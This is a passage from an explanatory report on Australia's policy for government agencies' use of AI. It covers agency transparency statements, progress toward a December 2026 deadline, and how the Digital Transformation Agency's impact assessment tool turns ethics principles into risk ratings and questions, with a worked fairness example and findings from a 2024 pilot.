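The best evidence of how agencies treat the policy is the transparency statements they have had to publish since February 2025. Weatherall and colleagues began searching for the statements that August. They first ran automated web searches of the kind a technically skilled member of the public might try, then went through agencies' websites using a list from the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner. There was no public list of the agencies that had to comply, and few agencies had followed the DTA's recommendation to link to their statement from a site-wide menu.

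They eventually collected 110 statements, some from bodies that had published voluntarily, but found none for another 30 bodies that the policy might cover. The DTA had given them a list of 92 entities that it considered bound by the policy, and they understood that it regarded all 92 as compliant. The list included the Australian National Preventive Health Agency, which closed in 2014. Region (2026) reported that the DTA considers some of the 30 out of scope, so the figure is better read as an upper limit on breaches.

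Many of the published statements weren't very informative. Nineteen repeated or paraphrased the DTA's wording about whether the public interacts with AI, or is significantly affected by it, "without human review". Treasury, for example, reported no such use. That could mean the public never deals with its AI, the effects are minor, or the effects are significant but subject to human review. Treasury had answered the question as asked, and the researchers blamed the wording of the standard, which combines three questions. Fourteen statements did not address human oversight, and seven of those came from agencies that were using AI.

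Some agencies did much better. IP Australia, for example, explained that the public directly used its fully automated tool for checking trade marks. Readers who know this can ask how the tool works or avoid it.

Version 2.0 didn't fix this problem. Agencies must now keep registers and carry out assessments, but they don't have to describe either in their transparency statements. An applicant for a benefit may therefore have no way of knowing whether an agency has assessed the system involved or what it concluded about fairness.

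Agencies also face no set consequence for ignoring the policy. Weatherall and colleagues found none in version 1.1 or its transparency standard, and the DTA attached no penalties to the duties it added in version 2.0. "Must" in the policy is an instruction within government, and a member of the public probably can't enforce it in court, because Australian courts have traditionally been reluctant to grant a remedy for breach of a policy rather than a law.

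Legislation will apply to a small part of what the DTA's policy covers. From 10 December 2026, five days before the DTA's main deadline, amendments to privacy law will require many agencies to include information about automated decision-making in their privacy policies. Unlike the DTA's requirements, this duty comes from an Act of Parliament.

### Progress before the December deadline

By late 2026, several agencies had reported putting the new duties in place. The Department of Social Services' gradual progress was typical. APS AI Tracker's *Department of Social Services* records that in January the department listed most of the requirements as in development, with due dates running to December. By July it had published an AI strategy and described its register and use case owners as "substantially implemented".

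The corporate regulator was quicker, and by March it had a register with named owners and an assessment process that incorporated the DTA's tool (APS AI Tracker, *Australian Securities and Investments Commission*). The education department reported in April that it was maintaining a register (APS AI Tracker, *Department of Education*), and the media regulator had made AI training mandatory by June (APS AI Tracker, *Australian Communications and Media Authority*).

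A few agencies have made the eight principles more prominent in their statements. APS AI Tracker's *Department of Home Affairs* records that the department's statement dated March 2026 dropped a reference to its own AI ethics policy and described an ethical approach aligned with the principles. The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner went further in October with a new statement that lists all eight and commits to AI ethics training for every staff member, according to APS AI Tracker's *Office of the Australian Information Commissioner*. The statement also cites the voluntary safety standard that the industry department had replaced a year earlier, and has a row of Xs in place of the date of the last update.

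Agencies are supposed to review and update their statements every year, but they can be late. APS AI Tracker's *Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet* shows that the department changed the date on its statement from 28 February 2025 to 1 May 2026, a gap of 14 months.

These are a handful of agencies' accounts of themselves, so they can't show how many agencies will meet the deadline or whether their assessments are any good. An outside check like the Australian National Audit Office's audit of the Tax Office could show this, but the DTA did not include routine outside checks in the policy.

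The government created another AI body in July 2026. The new office will coordinate work on national AI standards, including energy and water rules for large data centres and copyright protection for Australian creators, according to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Office of AI*. In *AI in Australia's interests*, Albanese, Ayres and Charlton expected Parliament to legislate the standards early in 2027. They did not give the office a role in checking how agencies use AI, so agencies remain responsible for applying the policy, and the DTA still collects their registers and high-risk notices.

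## How the impact assessment turns each principle into questions

The impact assessment is a form with 12 sections that public servants fill in. The first four sections are a screening stage, and an agency can stop there if it rates every risk as low. Sections 5 to 11 cover seven of the eight principles, one per section, and section 12 covers legal checks, remaining risks and review. The other principle, wellbeing, has no section of its own.

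An assessing officer fills in the form and an approving officer signs it off. According to the Digital Transformation Agency, the assessing officer can be a risk specialist or a project officer from the team that wants to use the AI, and the accountable use case owner can take one of the two roles. They should consult experts when a use is complex, but nobody outside their agency has to approve their answers.

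### Screening for risk

In section 1, the officer describes the use case and records why the policy covers it. In section 2, the officer must first describe the problem the agency wants to solve, without mentioning AI. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Guidance for the artificial intelligence impact assessment tool* (2025) gives the example of an agency that receives too many public submissions to engage with them properly. The officer then explains how AI would help and outlines alternatives without AI, which may be cheaper, safer or more reliable. This order makes it a little harder for an agency to buy a product first and look for a use afterwards.

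Section 2 also covers much of the wellbeing principle. The officer identifies the people whom the system could affect, directly or indirectly, and explains the expected benefits, using either a reasoned argument or measures that the agency can check after deployment. Section 3 covers the possible harms. Officers should consider the benefits before deciding whether to accept a significant risk, but the DTA doesn't specify how large a benefit has to be, so how to weigh benefits against harms remains as open as it was in 2019.

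Section 3 lists eight risks: less accessible services, unfair discrimination, stereotyping, harm to people, organisations or the environment, privacy problems, security problems arising from the data, security problems arising from the system, and damage to public confidence in the government. The officer estimates how likely each one is and how bad it would be, then looks up the rating in a matrix. The matrix below comes from the 2024 pilot version, the Digital Transformation Agency's *3. Threshold assessment*, and also appears in the agency's general advice, *Risk assessment for use of AI*.

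| Consequence | Rare | Unlikely | Possible | Likely | Almost certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insignificant | Low | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Minor | Low | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Moderate | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium | High |
| Major | Medium | Medium | High | High | High |
| Severe | Medium | High | High | High | High |

Six of the 25 combinations produce a low rating. The highest of the eight ratings becomes the overall rating, so a low security risk can't offset a high risk of discrimination. The Digital Transformation Agency's *3. Inherent risk assessment* says officers should choose the higher rating if they are unsure or disagree.

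If all eight risks are low, the assessing officer can recommend ending the assessment at section 4, but the approving officer must review the reasoning and agree. If any risk is medium or high, the agency must complete the remaining sections, change what the system does until every risk is low, or drop the project.

### What agencies have to answer on each principle

| Principle | Section | An example of what the agency should do | What the agency decides |
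|---|---|---|---|
| Human, societal and environmental wellbeing | 2 and 3 | Explain the expected benefits and rate the risk of harm | How much benefit justifies a risk |
| Fairness | 5 | Document a definition of fairness | The definition, the measure and the limit |
| Reliability and safety | 6 | Describe test results or plans for testing | How accurate the system needs to be |
| Privacy protection and security | 7 | Screen the project for privacy risks | Whether the risks call for a full privacy assessment |
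| Transparency and explainability | 8 | Tell people when they are dealing with AI | How much detail to publish |
| Contestability | 9 | Notify people when AI materially influenced an action that significantly affects them | Whether the influence and the effect were large enough |
| Human-centred values | 10 | Check the use against human rights obligations | Whose advice to seek |
| Accountability | 11 | Explain how a person or the agency stays responsible for decisions | When staff can override the system |

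Contestability benefits most from this extra detail. The 2019 principle applied only to "significant" effects and left the word almost undefined. The Digital Transformation Agency, in its guidance on section 9, counts an effect as significant if it changes someone's circumstances, behaviour, interests or choices, for example their access to housing, health services or food. It also counts effects on legal rights, penalties and contracts.

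The DTA's definition of an action "materially influenced" by AI includes cases where the AI recommended a decision to a human or provided substantive analysis, so an agency can't avoid giving notice just by having an official make the final decision. The notice should explain how to challenge the action, and using AI should not reduce anyone's ordinary rights of review. Where the law allows an internal review, the DTA suggests that a different or more senior officer could conduct it, a point the national framework left open.

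However, the guidance mostly sets out what agencies "should" do. The Attorney-General's Department is working on a legal framework for automated decisions, following a recommendation of the royal commission into Robodebt, a scheme that unlawfully raised debts against welfare recipients. Until Parliament passes such a law, a claimant's right to notice will depend on existing legislation and the agency's own practice.

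Some of the other sections also go well beyond the 2019 wording. Under reliability and safety, an agency buying a model should consider whether it will work in Australia if it was trained mostly on American data, and whether the supplier could have designed it to promote certain products. The agency should also be able to switch the system off quickly. If the data concerns Indigenous people, the agency must follow a separate government framework that recognises the privacy of groups as well as individuals.

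The DTA points out that privacy law covers personal information that an AI system infers, as well as information that staff put into it. This gives legal backing to part of the 2019 principle's concern with inferences. Unlike the principle, the guidance on human rights lists the seven international treaties that define the relevant rights, but it doesn't explain when an agency may justifiably interfere with those rights.

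Agencies can answer some questions by explaining why they did not follow a practice. An agency that isn't planning a pilot should give its reasons and describe how else it will test the system. One that hasn't checked its human rights obligations should explain why. These explanations give an approving officer something to question, but an agency can complete the form without following every practice in it.

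### An invented example: checking benefit claims

Suppose an agency wants a model to flag benefit claims that may be invalid, so that staff can check them before paying. The agency and all the figures here are invented.

The assessing officer starts with the risk of unfair discrimination. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Risk consequence rating advice*, written for the pilot, defines "likely" as a probability of 61% to 90%. A "moderate" consequence is noticeable harm to certain people or groups that needs a targeted response. The officer chooses both, so the risk is rated medium and the agency has to complete the full assessment.

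Other officers could reasonably disagree. One might call the consequence "major" because claimants could go without money for food while they wait, which would make the rating high. Another might expect a few isolated mistakes that staff would soon correct, and call the risk "unlikely" and "minor", which would make the rating low. None of them has seen test results, because testing comes in section 6.

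In section 5 the agency defines fairness as wrongly flagging valid claims at similar rates in two groups, A and B. It allows the model to wrongly flag at most 7% of valid claims overall, with a gap of at most three percentage points between the groups. It then tests the model on 10,000 valid claims.

| | Group A | Group B | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid claims | 8,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
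| Wrongly flagged | 400 | 200 | 600 |
| Error rate | 5% | 10% | 6% |

The model meets the overall limit, but the five-point gap between the groups exceeds the other limit. If the agency had set only the overall limit, the model would have passed, because group A makes up four-fifths of the claims and its results largely determine the average. To meet both limits without doing worse for group A, the agency would have to reduce the wrong flags in group B from 200 to 160.

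The agency chose the three-point limit, and the model would have passed with a limit of six. A different definition of fairness could also have changed the result. Suppose the model correctly flags 600 invalid claims in group A and 300 in group B. Its flags then total 1,000 in group A and 500 in group B, and 60% are correct in each group. An agency that defined fairness as equally reliable flags for both groups would find no gap, although people in group B with valid claims are still twice as likely to have theirs flagged.

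The DTA acknowledges that definitions of fairness can conflict and leaves the choice to the agency. It recommends that the agency consult the people affected, explain how it balanced competing priorities and be open about the definition it chose. The agency should also set measurable limits and plan what to do if the system exceeds them. This improves on the 2019 principle, under which an agency could call a model fair without calculating anything. But the DTA doesn't set the limits, so two agencies could test the same model, complete the form properly and reach opposite conclusions about whether it is fair.

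An agency also doesn't have to reach a particular result. It must finish the assessment before deployment, but the DTA sets no maximum for the risk that remains. The agency could fix the model, limit its use, or accept the five-point gap and record the remaining risk in section 12. It could also raise its limit to six points, since the DTA encourages agencies to revisit their definitions in response to feedback and real-world outcomes. Raising the limit is sensible if the agency has learned something about fairness, but doing so only because the model failed would evade the test.

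The law limits these choices. Documenting a definition of fairness does not make it lawful if it breaches anti-discrimination law, and the Digital Transformation Agency warns agencies not to treat the impact assessment tool as authorising a use of AI.

The agency also has to decide what to tell claimants. If a flag delays a payment that someone relies on, the guidance on contestability probably calls for the agency to tell them that AI influenced the delay. The case for telling them is weaker if staff clear the claim the same day. Even when it tells claimants that AI was involved, the agency may withhold details about the model if publishing them would significantly increase the risk of fraud.

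### What the 2024 pilot found

The Digital Transformation Agency (DTA) tested a draft of the tool with 21 volunteer agencies from September to November 2024. The agencies reported 43 assessments, according to the DTA's *Context, data and rationale*. Of these, 22 ended at the threshold stage, 14 went further, and agencies did not specify the type of the other seven. Only two use cases had a high-risk rating. Agencies did not complete any of the 14 longer assessments during the pilot.

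Sixteen agencies returned 23 surveys. In 57% of them, respondents rated the process four out of five for usefulness, and nobody gave it five. About 70% found the questions clear, 65% said the tool had helped them identify risks their existing processes would have missed, and 41% said the assessment had led to changes in their project.

These results are encouraging for the screening stage, but they provide much less evidence about the questions on each principle. Thirteen of the 23 surveys came from people who had completed only the threshold assessment. The DTA was also studying how easy the process was to use, not whether officers' answers were correct, so a respondent who found a new risk may have missed a more serious one.

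Nearly 90% of respondents completed the form within five working days, but many were assessing simple uses and could stop early. One assessment took more than 20 working days and involved over 20 officials, including privacy, legal, fraud and cyber security staff.

The Digital Transformation Agency (DTA) acknowledged the limits of its data. The pilot was short, few agencies took part, five of them returned no survey, and participants disagreed. Most tested low-risk uses at an early stage, and none tested reassessing a system after it changed. The DTA also said that officers unfamiliar with AI might have rated some risks as low when they were not.

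The DTA found no strong evidence for central oversight of high-risk uses, partly because agencies had reported only two. But if officers were underrating risks, the true number could have been higher, which would weaken that conclusion. The DTA later set up its advisory committee despite its earlier finding.

The Digital Transformation Agency (2025) called the tool "a strong foundation" for assessing risks when it announced the pilot's results. That's fair, because the draft helped people notice problems, but nobody finished a full assessment, so the pilot couldn't show that the full assessment worked.

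Rating risks was the most common difficulty. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Findings and recommendations* reports that 43% of survey responses identified the risk assessment as particularly challenging. The draft required officers to rate each risk after allowing for their planned safeguards, so they had to judge both the danger and how well the safeguards would work. Participants also said that officers "don't know what they don't know" about AI.

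Legal review was another obstacle. Legal teams usually needed several weeks, wanted to know exactly what they were approving, and sometimes would have had to pay for outside advice.

### What changed in the final tool

The most important change was to rate inherent risk first. In the benefits example, an officer using the pilot version could have lowered the discrimination rating by promising monthly bias checks. Under the final version, the officer must rate the risk without those checks, then record in section 12 how much the checks reduce it. The DTA also removed the option of adding controls to reduce the threshold rating to low, although agencies can still change the system's scope or function.

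This doesn't remove the problem completely, because inherent risk still takes account of "existing baseline or standard controls". If staff already check every claim before refusing it, the officer could count those checks and give a lower rating. That rating would be reasonable if staff examine each claim independently, but too low if they usually accept whatever the model suggests.

The difference between the versions matters because some agencies refer to both. For example, the Department of Finance names both the pilot framework and the final tool in a description of its AI use reproduced by ANU Cybernetics, part of the Australian National University. An officer could give the same system a low rating under the pilot's instructions and a medium rating under the final tool's.

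The DTA also made the legal questions easier to complete. Officers now identify the laws that apply and record whether the agency has sought legal advice. They should summarise only the subject of the advice, because including its content could end the agency's right to keep it confidential. A reviewer may therefore learn that lawyers considered privacy but not what they concluded.

### When an officer wrongly rates a risk as low

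The final tool still depends heavily on the first rating. In the benefits example, an officer who rates discrimination as unlikely and minor and the other seven risks as low can recommend ending the assessment at section 4. If the approving officer agrees, nobody has to define fairness or compare the error rates of groups A and B, a later step that would have exposed the mistake.

In the pilot, less experienced officers tended to underrate or overlook risks they didn't know about, according to the Digital Transformation Agency's summary of participants' feedback. The agency considered a checklist of features that would automatically raise a system's rating above low. The final guidance instead has longer advice on judging risk, including a reminder that officers may lack the life experience to appreciate how discrimination affects marginalised groups.

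Other governments leave less to the officer's overall judgement. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* calculates a system's impact level from answers to 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, covering factors such as the system's design, data and type of decision. In New South Wales, answers to 16 questions determine both the risk level and the checks an agency must carry out, according to Apolitical's *New South Wales AI assessment framework*. The state's AI office said this replaced "lengthy, subjective self-assessments", as reported in iTnews' *NSW gov to make AI risk assessments less "subjective"*.

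Officials can answer those questions wrongly too, and a fixed questionnaire may miss an unusual danger that a thoughtful officer would notice. But a reviewer can more easily check what type of decision a system makes than whether a harm is "unlikely". Fixed scoring would probably catch more of the mistakes that inexperienced officers made in the pilot.

Another gap is that none of the eight risks is directly about whether people can understand a result, challenge it or find out who is responsible for it. The pilot had a ninth risk, influencing decisions that affect people, but the DTA dropped it from the final list. A system that materially influences administrative decisions does come under the policy, but that only guarantees the threshold assessment. An officer could believe that a system is accurate, secure and unlikely to hurt anyone, rate all eight risks as low, and never reach the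 questions about notice and review.

A low rating doesn't exempt an agency from privacy, discrimination or administrative law, and the agency still has to monitor the system. The cautious instructions and the small number of low cells in the matrix should also catch some mistakes. But these safeguards depend mostly on people in the same agency noticing that the first rating was wrong. An agency could reduce the danger by answering the fairness and contestability questions for every system that influences decisions about people, whatever its rating. Some pilot participants did something similar, continuing past the threshold with low-risk systems as an exercise.
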